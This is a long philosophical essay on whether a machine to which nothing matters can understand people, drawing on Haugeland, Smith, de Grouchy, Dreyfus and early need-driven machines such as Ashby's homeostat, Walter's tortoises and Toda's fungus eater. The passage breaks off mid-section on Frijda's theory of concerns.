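# Whether a machine can understand people if nothing matters to it

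## The argument and its terms

People work out what others believe, want, intend and feel, and use this to predict what others will do and decide how to treat them. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind. Many philosophers and some AI researchers doubt that a machine can have it in full, because a machine has no stakes, meaning nothing that it stands to gain or lose itself. They argue that people understand one another partly because they too can be hurt, want things and feel afraid, and that a machine with nothing like this would understand people badly or not at all.

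Suppose a manager reads an employee's mistake aloud in a meeting and people laugh. The employee laughs too, and says that at least somebody read the report. An observer who goes by her laugh will conclude that she found it funny, and may bring the joke up again at lunch. To read her correctly, the observer has to see that she cares what these people think of her, that the manager has just lowered her in their eyes, and that she is laughing to limit the damage, because showing hurt would have made it worse. The observer could then predict that she will probably check her next report three times, and that a kind word in front of the others may feel like a second humiliation. The philosopher John Haugeland based his version of the argument on cases like this one. According to Lancaster University's course page *The Prospects for AI*, he held that only someone who shares such vulnerabilities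 can understand some of the things people say.

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Understanding people requires grasping why things matter to them.
2. Grasping why things matter to others depends on things mattering to oneself.
3. Nothing matters to present machines.
4. So the understanding that present machines have of people is limited.

The opening premise is hard to deny in the colleague's case, but plenty of everyday prediction does not require it, such as predicting that the stranger at the bus stop will get on the bus. Most of the dispute is about the step from other people's concerns to one's own, which can be read as a performance claim or a constitutive claim. The performance claim is that an agent without stakes will predict, interpret or respond to people less well. The constitutive claim is that such an agent does not understand people, however well it performs.

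Different evidence bears on each claim. The performance claim would be in doubt if an agent with no stakes read the colleague as well as her friends do, or if people with very little fear or pain turned out to read fear and pain in others normally. Neither finding would count against the constitutive claim, which could be true even if an agent scored perfectly. That claim depends on arguments about what understanding is and what a score might leave out. Haugeland made much the same distinction in an interview, Eurozine's *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility*. He said he had argued that an earlier generation of language programs failed in practice, and had tried to explain why, whereas the philosopher John Searle had argued that such programs would have understood nothing even if they had worked.

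Recent authors divide along this line too. O'Driscoll and Dechant, in *Processed Empathy*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop, take the constitutive side. They argue that living things care because they can be injured and die, whereas a chatbot runs on hardware indifferent to its own survival and so cannot care in the sense that therapy requires. They grant that such a system can infer what a user intends and respond sensibly. Currie (2026), in *Why We Cannot Empathize With ChatGPT*, places ChatGPT among agents that lack epistemic states, values or interests. But she calls it an open empirical question whether some kinds of chatbot can understand a human perspective, so she presumably does not think the lack of interests settles it.

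*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that good test answers about morally loaded situations do not show that a system has the understanding or concern that would normally lie behind them. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) takes a middle position by distinguishing two kinds of understanding. It holds that current models have substantial functional understanding in bounded domains but lack the body, continuing learning and stable internal state that would support human, experiential understanding. Someone who accepts this distinction can reject the constitutive claim for functional understanding and keep it for experiential understanding.

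The premise that nothing matters to present machines is a different kind of premise, because it describes machines at a particular time and engineers might make it false. The supply claim is that design, training or artificial evolution can give a machine stakes and concerns of its own. A concern is a lasting disposition to treat some outcome as good or bad, and it steers what the agent notices and does. Someone can hold both the constitutive claim and the supply claim, and conclude that building a machine that understands people requires building one that needs something. O'Driscoll and Dechant would disagree, since they think it is a mistake to assume that mental states can run on any hardware.

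### How people read one another

Whether an observer needs concerns of her own depends partly on how theory of mind works in people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes the two main answers. Proponents of the "theory-theory" hold that people rely, mostly without noticing, on laws about minds, such as the law that a person who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will, other things being equal, decide on that action. Some of them think children learn these laws by testing hypotheses, as scientists do, while others think much of the theory is innate. Simulation theorists, beginning with Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, reply that people don't need the laws because they can use their own minds as a model. A chess player who wants to predict her opponent's next move imagines having the opponent's position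 and aims, decides what she would do, and attributes that decision to the opponent. Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols compared the first method to predicting an airplane's behavior by calculating from aerodynamics, and the second to building a model of the airplane and testing it.

Simulation theory supports the argument from stakes less than one might expect. A man who is not thirsty can imagine wanting a beer and deciding to enter the café, yet stay where he is, because he has run his decision-making off-line, on pretended inputs. So the simulator does not need the desire itself, but he may need the machinery that produces desires, depending on how simulation is defined. Susan Hurley defined it as reusing, for a second purpose, a mechanism that normally serves one's own seeing or deciding. On her definition, a system that has never wanted anything has nothing to reuse. Alvin Goldman emphasized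 resemblance between the imagined state and the real one, which seems to leave more room for a machine.

An early reply to Haugeland, *Does Artificial Intelligence Require Artificial Ego?* (1990), raises two objections. The first is that Haugeland had not shown that a system must simulate "ego involvement" (his term for having one's self at stake) to understand it. Knowledge about it may be enough, as theory-theorists would expect. The second is that even if simulation is necessary, a system might simulate ego involvement without having any.

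The philosopher Daniel Dennett raised a difficulty for simulation theory. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind, he wrote, what comes to mind depends on his knowledge of physics, and pretending to be another person should be no different. Heal and Goldman answered that people, unlike bridges, are similar enough to the person simulating them that no theory is needed. That answer works for people, but it implies that a machine built quite unlike a person would have to work from a theory, roughly as Dennett does with the bridge. The performance claim then depends on whether a learned theory can be good enough.

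An observer to whom nothing matters might understand people worse in some ways and better in at least one. Suppose the observer knows that a boy called Jimmy is happy every time he finds a dollar. The rule has exceptions, and some simulation theorists think people catch them by imagining themselves in Jimmy's place and checking the rule against the result. If they are right, an observer with only the rules should go wrong in unusual situations. But simulation also leads to errors. Because setting aside one's own preferences takes effort, simulation theorists predict that people will often assume others want or think what they themselves would. An observer with no preferences should be less prone to this error, since it would have none to set aside.

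Some simulation may be automatic. In a 2003 brain-imaging experiment, Wicker and colleagues showed participants videos of disgusted faces and then had them inhale foul odours. One region, the left anterior insula, responded preferentially in both conditions. Simulation theorists take this to mean that observers use their own disgust to recognise someone else's. Critics of such "mirroring" findings, most of whom are concerned with actions rather than emotions, object that the activity need not produce recognition and might follow it. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft proposed that a better test of how much a faculty matters is what happens when it is missing or damaged. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, simulation theorists have never given a principled account of how large an impairment would have to be to count. Many theorists now think people use both simulation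 and theory, but disagree about which they rely on more.

Gordon also argues that to represent something as having a mind is to represent it as another "I", a being in whose place one could imaginatively put oneself. An agent that couldn't do this would not represent minds at all. But it might still predict and explain behaviour from a theory of internal states, without thinking of those states as anyone's. If Gordon's argument is sound, it supports the constitutive claim but not the performance claim.

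The word "empathy" covers several of these abilities. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* notes that researchers often count this knowledge as empathy no matter how the observer got it, so inferring that a woman is sad from what one knows about depression would qualify. Affective empathy is being moved by what another person feels while knowing that the feeling is a response to them. Sympathy is concern for someone's welfare, with or without sharing their feeling. Personal distress is directed at oneself. After the meeting, one co-worker may know that the colleague is hurt but not mind, another may wince with her, a third may feel sorry for her, and a fourth may want to leave the room.

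Tests can also measure one of these abilities without the others. Schaich Borg and Read (2024), in *What Is Required for Empathic AI?*, describe the Sally–Anne test, a standard test of theory of mind. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the person taking the test has to say where Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket. Getting it right requires knowing what Sally saw and what she therefore believes, but not knowing what she feels, or feeling anything. Tests in which people name the emotion in a photographed face require knowledge of a feeling, but the person answering still doesn't need to feel anything. Schaich Borg and Read conclude that different uses of AI call for different abilities. A program that answers medical questions needs to phrase its answers so that patients listen and come back, whereas a program acting as a therapist may need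 patients to sense that it is genuinely motivated to help them. The performance claim could therefore be true for some jobs and not others.

### How machines learn

The supply claim rests on three methods of shaping a machine's behaviour without writing out that behaviour by hand.

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in a real or simulated environment, and a rule chosen by the designers turns the results into a number, the reward. A chess program might get 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is how it selects actions in each situation, to maximize total reward over time. Later rewards usually count for a little less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, with γ slightly below 1. The agent acts mostly at random at first, but actions that lead to more reward than expected become more probable, and many trials can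 produce a competent policy. The reward is used to calculate changes to the program, and designers commonly stop computing it when training ends. It doesn't supply the program with energy or repair it. Reward is therefore not in itself a stake, although training on reward might still produce a system that has one.

Artificial evolution starts with a population of many variants of a program, often small neural networks (webs of simple computing units) whose connection strengths form a list of numbers. Designers let each variant act, score the results, copy the high scorers with small random changes, and discard the rest. Sometimes they also combine the lists of two parents. Over hundreds or thousands of generations, the population can come to behave in ways that nobody designed. Some versions have no score. A program disappears when it runs out of simulated energy, and only programs that copy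 themselves before then leave descendants. Because failure in these versions affects the program itself, they are a more natural place to look for stakes.

A language model is a neural network, typically with billions of adjustable numbers, that takes in text and computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Training goes through an enormous body of text, repeatedly adjusting the numbers slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. People wrote most of that text, much of it about what mattered to them, so the model can learn a great deal about experiences it has not had, such as being humiliated in a meeting. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers, and usually with reinforcement learning as well. In one common method, human raters choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices,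 and its predictions serve as the reward. O'Driscoll and Dechant complain that, at this later stage, developers of companion chatbots optimise for engagement and the user's approval. The adjustable numbers usually stay fixed during ordinary use.

### Four marks of a concern

A system trained by any of these methods may behave as if something mattered to it. Four marks help to tell whether it has a concern:

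1. Things can go better or worse for the system itself.
2. This changes what the system notices and does.
3. The disposition lasts from one occasion to the next.
4. It is not merely instrumental, that is, the system does not pursue the aim only as a means to another.

A robot vacuum cleaner behaves in some ways as if its battery level mattered to it. It monitors the battery, drives back to its charger when the level drops, and does the same every day. But it charges in order to clean, and charging would serve no purpose if its owner deleted the cleaning task. A flat battery is also more a nuisance for the owner than a misfortune for the machine, which sits undamaged until somebody plugs it in.

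The requirement that a concern should last has a precedent in Harry Frankfurt's distinction between caring and desire. Rousse's *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt* explains that, for Frankfurt, a desire may exist only for a moment, while someone who cares about a thing looks ahead and thinks of himself as having a future. Psychologists of emotion have a less demanding notion. A lecture slide, OFAI's *Appraisal theory of emotions*, describes concerns as short- to long-term dispositions to want some situation to occur or not to occur, which are inactive while conditions remain within reasonable bounds. Calm behaviour in normal conditions is therefore weak evidence that a machine lacks a concern, and a tester has to push conditions out of bounds and observe the machine's response.

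It is hard to judge whether a language model has lasting concerns. *Six misconceptions about large language models* says these models lack persistent learning and a stable internal state, which is evidence against such concerns. Yet a disposition fixed during training would reappear in every conversation, which is a kind of persistence. Experiments can provide some evidence about persistence, changes in behaviour and, with more difficulty, whether an aim is instrumental. It is much harder to tell from a system's behaviour whether anything goes better or worse for the system itself.

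Some authors require more than the four marks. O'Driscoll and Dechant hold that a thing that cares must be mortal. Others require precariousness, meaning that a system ceases to exist unless it keeps acting to maintain itself. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) adds the capacity to take responsibility, and several of the definitions of empathy that Schaich Borg and Read survey require conscious experience. A machine could have all four marks without meeting any of these conditions.

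## The first statements of the argument, 1759 to 1979

Adam Smith began his account of morality in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) with the idea that people need feelings of their own to understand the feelings of others. He gave the example of a man whose brother is on the rack. While the man himself is comfortable, he can't perceive his brother's pain through his own senses. He can only imagine what he would feel in his brother's place, and he can imagine this only by copying impressions from his own senses. The result is a weaker version of the pain, which, according to Smith, is how the man forms an idea of what his brother suffers and why he shudders at it.

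Smith therefore uses one process to explain both cognitive and affective empathy, but his evidence mostly concerns the affective kind. People who see a blow about to land on someone's leg pull back their own. A crowd watching a dancer on a slack rope twists and balances as he does, and some people itch when they look at a beggar's sores. In each case the observers react as if the thing were happening to them. But the people who flinch must already have seen where the blow will land, so flinching is not how they found out about it, though it might be how they grasp that it will hurt.

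For Smith, an observer needs senses capable of pain and an imagination that can rearrange what she has felt, but she need not have had the same experience. Few of his readers can have been on the rack, but they could imagine the pain. He thought people feel even for the dead, because they imagine lying in a cold grave and being aware of it. He called this an illusion, and he gave other cases in which the observer feels something that the other person does not. A mother listening to her sick infant is terrified of what may happen, while the infant feels only the discomfort of the moment. People blush for a rude man who doesn't know he is being rude. Smith's explanation is that sympathy comes less from seeing an emotion than from considering the situation that caused it. An observer therefore learns through sympathy how she would feel in a situation, but she may be wrong about how the person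 in it feels.

She also needs information that her feelings can't supply. People who see a furious man without knowing what provoked him tend to side with whoever he is angry with, and they first ask someone in grief what has happened.

Smith also says that an observer uses his own feelings as a measure, judging whether someone else's grief or anger is excessive by comparing it with what he would feel himself. An observer who felt nothing could perhaps still estimate how angry someone was, but would have to learn from other people how much anger is too much.

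Sophie de Grouchy, in *Letters on Sympathy* (1798), which she published with her French translation of Smith's book, complained that he had described sympathy without tracing its cause. To explain it, she argued that physical pain combines a local pain at the injury with a general discomfort throughout the body, which may outlast the local pain. The general discomfort is much the same for many different injuries, and remembering an injury brings some of it back. Someone who has been in pain often enough forms an abstract idea of pain, and then the idea alone is enough to revive the discomfort. Seeing or learning that another creature is in pain has the same effect, and de Grouchy held that sympathy with physical pain consists of this revived discomfort.

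De Grouchy's requirement is more definite than Smith's. The observer must have been in pain repeatedly, and must have kept a trace of it that an idea can set off. She therefore predicted that people would respond more readily to afflictions they have had themselves, and that the rich and powerful would respond less, because their wealth keeps misery at a distance.

But in de Grouchy's account, people recognise suffering before they sympathise with it. Children begin to sympathise once they can recognise the signs of pain, and adults sympathise when they see those signs or otherwise know that someone is suffering. Her theory explains why this knowledge moves us. It seems to allow that someone who had never been in pain could learn the signs and report them correctly. She could reply that such a person would have no proper idea of what the signs indicated, because the abstract idea of pain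 comes from having felt pain. That reply supports the constitutive claim but gives little support to the performance claim.

De Grouchy also asked how surgeons can probe a wound without their hands trembling. She thought that repetition hardens them, but that the more important reason is their habit of seeing the patient as someone to save, which precedes the painful impression and blocks it. The surgeon shares very little of the patient's pain but still wants the patient to live. If she is right, an observer can care about someone without sharing that person's feelings, and may be better able to help as a result.

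De Grouchy introduces the infant in her second letter. Each person depends on particular others for necessities, beginning in the cradle, where a baby smiles most at the wet-nurse who feeds it and cries when it is out of her arms. Because our well-being depends on these people, we have a stake in what happens to them, and it comes to affect us too. De Grouchy has already explained sympathy in general, and she uses the nurse to explain why we feel more for some people than for others. She says the attachment later works by habit, without conscious thought of one's own interests. The philosopher Cameron Buckner has since applied her account to AI.

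### Needs and relevance

Smith and de Grouchy wrote about creatures that already had feelings, and did not ask how well a mind without feelings would understand people. Hubert Dreyfus came much closer to that question in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), although he was writing about intelligence in general. The AI programs of his day stored facts as separate statements and used explicit rules to retrieve and combine them. As the number of facts grew, the programs had more trouble finding the few that were relevant to the problem.

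People rarely have this trouble, and Dreyfus thought this was because their needs and personal history shape what they perceive. A hungry woman who walks into a kitchen notices the bread and does not consider the number of floor tiles. In Dreyfus's terms, her needs give rise to goals, her goals to tasks, and her tasks organise what she perceives, so that some things stand out before she has examined anything. Similarly, a street corner where someone once got hurt looks threatening to him at once, without his having to recall a fact about it. Because a program has no needs, Dreyfus argued, it is left with "an unwieldy mass of neutral data".

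Dreyfus rejected an answer that an engineer might give, that the program only needs a list of objectives with a number for the importance of each, which decision theorists call a utility function. He objected that in practice objectives had not been enough even for simple problem-solving programs, whose programmers had quietly supplied their own judgments about which operations mattered most. He also thought that a program consults its list only at set intervals, to check its progress and choose the next step, whereas a person's concern is present the whole time and shapes what the person notices. He made the same complaint about Herbert Simon and Walter Reitman, who had proposed programs in which an "emotion" could interrupt one task to start another. He argued that human emotions accompany and guide thinking all along.

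His remaining objection was that people often feel restless without knowing what they need, and find out only when something satisfies them. A man who falls in love with a particular woman did not need her before they met, but afterwards he sees himself as having lacked her all along. Dreyfus concluded that nobody could write such needs down in advance, and that a digital machine, which passes through a series of determinate states, could not simulate them. The second conclusion does not follow, because a program can be in a definite state at every step and still have objectives that are vague or that change with what happens to it.

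The psychologist N. S. Sutherland had taken the opposite view. He called hunger, thirst, the sexual drive and the avoidance of pain "parochial", since one could imagine complex systems that behaved intelligently without them. Dreyfus answered that bodily needs, directly or indirectly, give people their sense of the task at hand. That may well be true of people, but it doesn't show that a machine couldn't get that sense from something else.

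Dreyfus was making a performance claim, and he forecast that further significant progress in AI was extremely unlikely. The forecast was wrong, perhaps partly because, as he acknowledged, the only technique that existed at the time was accumulating facts. A language model, trained on what people have written, may pick up their sense of what is relevant without needing anything itself. On the supply claim, Dreyfus was less pessimistic than his title suggests. He saw no reason in principle why someone could not build an artificial agent with a body if its components were sufficiently like those of a human being, but he denied that a digital computer could be such an agent.

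### Four kinds of holism

Haugeland, whom Dreyfus thanked for criticising his manuscript, brought the argument back to understanding people. His "Understanding Natural Language", published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in 1979, set out what a machine would need to handle ordinary English. He thought language was a good test of intelligence in general, because nobody can understand a text without understanding what it is about. The test also had a clear criterion, quoted on Lancaster University's course page, that the machine should be able to use a text to answer the questions competent people could answer from it.

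Haugeland wrote about holism, by which he meant that one cannot understand what someone is saying by understanding the pieces separately and adding up the results. He distinguished four kinds of holism.

The holism of intentional interpretation concerns beliefs and desires. If a man lies down in the middle of the road, he may be exhausted, he may be protesting against heavy lorries, or he may believe he is a strip of asphalt. Which explanation is reasonable depends on what else he believes. If he thinks he is in his bedroom, he is probably exhausted.

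Common-sense holism concerns general knowledge. In "I left my raincoat in the bathtub, because it was still wet", a reader knows at once that the raincoat was wet, although grammatically "it" could be the bathtub. "The box was in the pen" is an older example, which Haugeland, in his Eurozine interview, credited to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960). A program may store the sizes of boxes, playpens and fountain pens, but it still has to identify size as the fact that settles the meaning, and the number of combinations of facts it might try grows explosively. Context can also change the meaning. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen.

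Situation holism concerns the particular circumstances that a text describes. In one example, a man called Khoja sees the moon in a well and decides to rescue it. He throws in a hook on a rope, the hook catches on a rock, and he pulls until the hook breaks loose and he falls on his back. He then sees the moon in the sky and is proud of having put it back. To follow the story, the reader has to keep track of what Khoja believes at each point and how it differs from what has happened, and general knowledge about wells and moons isn't enough for that.

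An observer could presumably do all of this without caring about anything. Haugeland introduced stakes with the fourth kind, existential holism. Some remarks and events make sense only in relation to a self that events can enlarge or diminish, as in guilt, shame and embarrassment. Haugeland argued that computers have no such self and "don't give a damn", and he concluded that nobody can separate thinking from feeling in understanding language.

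### The rat, the devil and the snake

Haugeland illustrated existential holism with three stories. In one, a friend of his keeps a white rat that follows her around campus. One day a dog frightens the rat, and it runs so far up the leg of her jeans that she might crush it if she moved. Very sheepishly, she lets down her jeans and pulls the rat out, and delighted passers-by applaud.

Haugeland wrote that most people find this funny largely because she is embarrassed. He argued that only a being with a sense of itself that matters to it, and that events can awkwardly compromise, can feel embarrassment. German has several equivalents for "sheepish", with different connotations (simple, stupid or bashful), and the translator must appreciate that the incident was embarrassing to pick the right one. Haugeland concluded that a machine would need a sense of self to speak a natural language.

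The second story is a joke in which Ralph asks his new friend Lucifer how someone so brilliant and beautiful got thrown out of heaven. Lucifer suggests a game in which he sits on a rock while Ralph praises him. After some hours Ralph is bored and proposes that they take turns. Lucifer sighs that this was all he had said. Haugeland held that the joke depends partly on guilt and shame. Lucifer presents a cataclysmic betrayal as a small slip anyone might make, and readers recognise the trick because they have been tempted to play down their own offences in the same way.

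That plausibly explains why people enjoy the joke, but a reader can get the point from what she knows and can infer. She has to know that Lucifer rebelled against God, work out that God must have been the one sitting on the rock, and see that "taking turns" is a ludicrously mild name for rebellion. It also helps to know that people make excuses, which a teacher who has heard many of them will know whether or not she has made any herself.

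The third story comes from Aesop. A farmer's son steps on a snake, and the snake bites and kills him. The father cuts off part of its tail, and the snake takes revenge by biting his animals until the farm is nearly ruined. The farmer brings the snake sweets and says that since they are now even, they should forget the matter and be friends again. The snake refuses, because the farmer will never forget his dead son and the snake will never forget its missing tail.

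Haugeland thought the reader's personal involvement was vital here too. The Lancaster page names no emotion for this fable, but the obvious candidates are grief and resentment. Unlike embarrassment, the father's grief is about his son and not about how he himself appears. Still, of the three stories, this one best fits the idea of a concern. The farmer's mistake is to treat the harms as debts that cancel out. Someone to whom nothing mattered might agree with him, because the harms on each side do seem equal. A person who has lost something irreplaceable knows that the loss still matters after the revenge is over.

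Even so, the fable is weak evidence that a reader must have suffered such a loss to understand it, because the snake explains the point in the last line. A better test would be to stop the story after the farmer's offer and ask the reader what the snake will do.

### Feeling embarrassed and knowing about embarrassment

The translation example is the part of Haugeland's argument that experiment can check. If he is right, a machine without a sense of self will get words like "sheepish" wrong, at least in stories where the reader has to appreciate an embarrassing moment. However well language models handle such cases, it is doubtful that the example supports his conclusion. To choose "bashful", the translator has to know that people are usually embarrassed to undress in front of strangers, that embarrassed people act bashfully, and that nothing in the story makes the woman simple or stupid,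 all of which is knowledge about embarrassment. The 1990 reply to Haugeland raised the same doubt about "ego involvement" in general.

Haugeland might answer that nobody could write down all such knowledge, because what embarrasses people depends on who is watching, what they know and what the person hoped they would think. The applause could make the woman feel better or much worse. Someone with a self-image to lose can judge this from her own reaction, but someone working from rules needs a rule about applause. This was a strong reply in 1979, when programmers had to write the rules by hand. It is weaker against a system that learns from millions of descriptions of embarrassing moments, though it may still carry some weight for situations unlike any of them.

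A reader's own embarrassment is also not always a good guide. Suppose the woman with the rat had been an exhibitionist who enjoyed the episode. The blushing spectator in Smith's example would feel embarrassed on her behalf and misdescribe her. To describe her correctly, he would have to set his own reaction aside and go by what he knew about her.

Haugeland's argument also fails to distinguish three things that an observer might have: knowledge of how embarrassment works, a self-image that can suffer, and past experience of embarrassment. His examples show at most that a competent reader needs the knowledge. People normally acquire it partly by being embarrassed, but a machine might acquire it in another way.

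The remark that computers don't give a damn suggests a different argument, which no translation could settle. In the Lancaster page's version, only a being with a sense of self can understand guilt and shame "in the way that counts". Haugeland's own criterion implies that what counts is answering questions correctly. If so, a machine that always chose the right word and could explain the joke would understand both stories, even if it didn't give a damn. If something more counts, the claim is about what understanding consists of, and Haugeland needs a reason for it other than the difficulty of translating "sheepish".

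He later offered one, though it has little to do with embarrassment. In the Eurozine interview, he used "giving a damn" for a scientist's commitment to making theory and observation agree. He argued that someone who did not mind when they conflicted could not be a scientist, because a claim is about the world only if the world can show it to be wrong, and somebody has to take responsibility for putting that right, sometimes by giving up the whole theory. *Haugeland's understanding* reads the 1979 essay in this later light and treats such care and responsibility as conditions for any understanding. On this view, a reader must care about being right, and a capacity for embarrassment is neither necessary nor sufficient for that.

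## Machines built with needs, 1948 to 2009

Engineers had been building machines with something like needs for more than twenty years when Dreyfus complained in 1972 that computer programs have no needs. They wanted to find out how animals adapt or how people plan, and they gave their machines needs because animals and people have them. Few hoped to make a machine that understood people, but their machines were the first practical attempts to make the supply claim true.

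### The homeostat

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby completed a machine called the homeostat in 1948. It was named after homeostasis, which means keeping internal conditions, such as energy or temperature, within the range an agent needs to continue. According to the British Library (2016), Ashby built the machine from military surplus parts, and its only purpose was to regain stability after a disturbance.

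The machine had four identical units, each with a magnet on top that could swing to either side of a central position. The further a magnet swung, the more current its unit sent to the other three. Those currents pushed the other magnets, which changed the currents that came back. Depending on the strength and direction of the connections, the magnets either settled in the centre and returned there after a push, or drove one another further out.

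Ashby then gave each unit a rotary switch with 25 positions. Each position set the unit's connections differently, using values he had taken from a table of random numbers. While the magnet stayed near the centre, the switch did not move. If the magnet swung out by about 45 degrees, a relay closed and the switch stepped from position to position until the magnet came back. Four switches gave 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Nothing in the machine indicated in advance which would work, so it dropped each combination that sent a magnet out of bounds and stopped at the first that kept them all within bounds.

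In one test Ashby reversed a connection by hand, and the first new switch position happened to restore stability. When he reversed it again, three positions failed before the fourth worked. In another test he tied two magnets together with a glass fibre, a complication he had not thought of when he built the machine. The homeostat found settings that were stable with the fibre in place, and became unstable again when he removed the fibre. An ordinary autopilot has no such ability, so if a mechanic connects it to the ailerons the wrong way round, it will keep making every roll worse.

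Ashby thought that animals learn in a similar way. A rat on an electrified floor jumps, squeals and bites the bars until it happens to press the pedal that stops the shocks, and after about ten trials it goes straight to the pedal. But he noted that in an animal, the limit that sets off a new attempt has to lie inside a second limit, beyond which the animal dies, and that the homeostat had only the first. A magnet at 45 degrees moved a switch and did no damage, so the machine had nothing to lose by failing. It also had no information about others, unless one counts the currents between its units.

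### The tortoises

W. Grey Walter, a neurophysiologist in Bristol, came closer to giving a machine something to lose. In 1949 he showed the press two small wheeled robots, Elmer and Elsie, which he called tortoises. Holland, in *The first biologically inspired robots*, used Walter's unpublished notes to explain how they worked. Each had a light sensor, a shell that closed a contact when it touched something, two motors and two vacuum tubes. In the dark, the steering motor turned the front wheel continuously and the tortoise wandered in loops. When the sensor picked up a moderate light, the steering stopped and the tortoise drove towards it at full speed. A very bright light restarted the steering, so the tortoise veered away. If the shell touched an obstacle, the tubes began to oscillate and the tortoise butted and turned, without responding to light, until it was free.

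Walter used the same circuit to make the tortoise recharge itself:

1. He put a charger and a 20-watt lamp inside a hutch.
2. With a full battery, the tortoise's amplifier was strong enough for the lamp to count as too bright, and the tortoise turned away.
3. As the battery ran down, the amplifier weakened. The same lamp now counted as moderate, so the tortoise drove into the hutch.
4. The charger held it there until the battery was full.
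5. The lamp then counted as too bright again, and the tortoise left.

Nothing in the circuit measured the battery. What newspapers called hunger was a useful side effect of a failing amplifier. It is unclear how well the arrangement worked. Holland found no record of a tortoise completing the whole cycle, and Walter admitted that most, if left alone, would run out of power on the way. The lamp eventually set the first hutch on fire, and nobody fitted a charger to its replacement.

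A tortoise could therefore lose its ability to move, which is more than the homeostat could lose. But a flat battery did not damage it, just as it does not damage the robot vacuum cleaner.

Walter's claims about the tortoises' social life were more ambitious. Each tortoise carried a headlamp that went out whenever its sensor picked up a light. When two met in the dark, each approached the other's lamp, which put out its own, and they circled slowly as if dancing. An exhibition text, which Walter either wrote or approved, called this a co-operative society that gave way to ruthless competition when the light in the hutch came on. Holland suspects that part of the behaviour came from candles Walter had fixed to the tortoises' backs to trace their paths on film. In either case, another tortoise registered only as a light or an obstacle, and the cooperation and rivalry were the observer's interpretation.

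### The fungus eater

The Japanese psychologist Masanao Toda imagined a robot instead of building one, and calculated what it ought to do. *The “Fungus Eater Approach” to Emotion* (Pfeifer, 1994) dates the idea to 1961, and Toda published it in 1962. The robot works alone on a planet called Taros, where its only goal is to collect as much uranium ore as possible. It needs energy to move, which it gets from wild fungi.

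Toda and Miyamae (1967), in *The Theory and an Experiment on a Simple Fungus-Eater Game*, worked out the best strategy for some simple cases. Suppose the robot travels along a chain of equal stretches, each of which offers two paths. With probability *p*, one path has a piece of ore and the other a fungus, and the robot can take only one. If it eats the fungus, it gives up a piece of ore but gains enough energy for *a* more stretches, on which it will come across *p* × *a* pieces of ore on average. If *pa* is less than 1, the robot should take the ore every time and starve when its first supply of energy runs out. With *p* = 0.2 and *a* = 4, for example, eating a fungus leads to only 0.8 more pieces of ore on average. If *a* is 6, it leads to 1.2 pieces, so the robot should eat. In that case, a robot with a fixed lifespan should eat until it has roughly enough energy to last to the end, and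 ignore fungi from then on.

Toda and Miyamae insisted that the robot was neither greedy nor determined to survive, though an observer who watched only the eating phase might well think it was both. They stipulated that it has no feelings, and that staying alive matters only because a dead robot collects nothing. Feeding itself is therefore only a means to its final aim, collecting uranium, which it pursues as an end in itself. But collecting uranium leaves the robot no better off. So it has something like a stake, because it can lose its life, and something like a final aim, but the two concern different things.

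The robot was alone on the planet, so it had no one to understand. Toda and Miyamae asked what would happen if there were several robots, for instance whether cooperation would benefit them, what a fair price for fungus would be, and how they might punish a broken contract. But Toda was mainly interested in using the robot to predict people. *Purposive Systems* (Massengill, 1964), a report on research for the US Air Force in which Toda took part, sets out the assumption that people behave optimally, given their constraints and their understanding of the task.

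Toda and Miyamae reported that a calculation about a robot without feelings predicted students' choices well in the simple game they had tested at Hokkaido University. It worked less well in a more complicated version, where ore and fungus could also appear separately. Most of the students kept their food roughly in proportion to the distance they had left, however common ore and fungus were. Toda and Miyamae did not fully trust this result, because the display was distracting and sometimes malfunctioned. The simple game is weak evidence against the performance claim. The calculation predicted what people would do without including feelings, but the students weren't hungry and had little at stake themselves.

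### Why a robot might need emotions

Toda later came to see emotions as mechanisms for survival. *Robotics and Emotion* (Pfeifer, Ishiguro and colleagues, 2012) gives Toda's example of a person exploring a wilderness, where fear makes the person stop exploring and look for an escape. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher argued more generally that any agent with many motives and limited time will need something like emotions.

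A hospital robot might have to deliver medicines, keep its battery charged, avoid bumping into patients and report fires. It can't reconsider all these aims at every step, so it needs a mechanism that lets the smell of smoke interrupt a delivery. The interruption may also affect its later work, for example by making it check each corridor for smoke. In *Why robots will have emotions*, Sloman and Croucher (1981) argued that emotions involve disturbances of this kind. When something satisfies or thwarts one motive, in reality or only in imagination, it can disturb what the agent is doing to serve its other motives. An agent with one motive and unlimited time would need such a mechanism much less.

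The argument is persuasive about how an agent with many motives has to work, but it doesn't show that the motives are the agent's own. If the hospital burned down while the robot was outside, the patients and the owners would bear the loss, although the robot would need the same interruptions. Sloman and Croucher's claim could therefore be true of a robot that has emotion-like states but nothing at stake. Their robot might not understand people either. It might have to know that a patient who is late for surgery will mind being held up, but it could treat that as just another fact to use in planning its route.

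Dreyfus objected to Herbert Simon's view of emotions, arguing that they do more than interrupt thinking. The same objection applies to *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing* (1991), in which Beaudoin and Sloman trace their approach to Simon's work of 1967. They thought existing theories were too simple to capture how people deal with their motives, and they proposed to design a better agent, though Dreyfus would have expected any digital agent to fail.

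### Frijda's concerns and ACRES

In the Dutch psychologist Nico Frijda's theory of emotion, which centres on concerns, an emotion signals that an event affects something a person cares about. A woman who hears a noise downstairs at night checks, without deliberating, whether it affects any of her concerns, such as her safety. If it does, she feels alarm. She then assesses what is happening and whether she can deal with it, and this produces an impulse, such as an urge to hide, that takes priority over going back to sleep.

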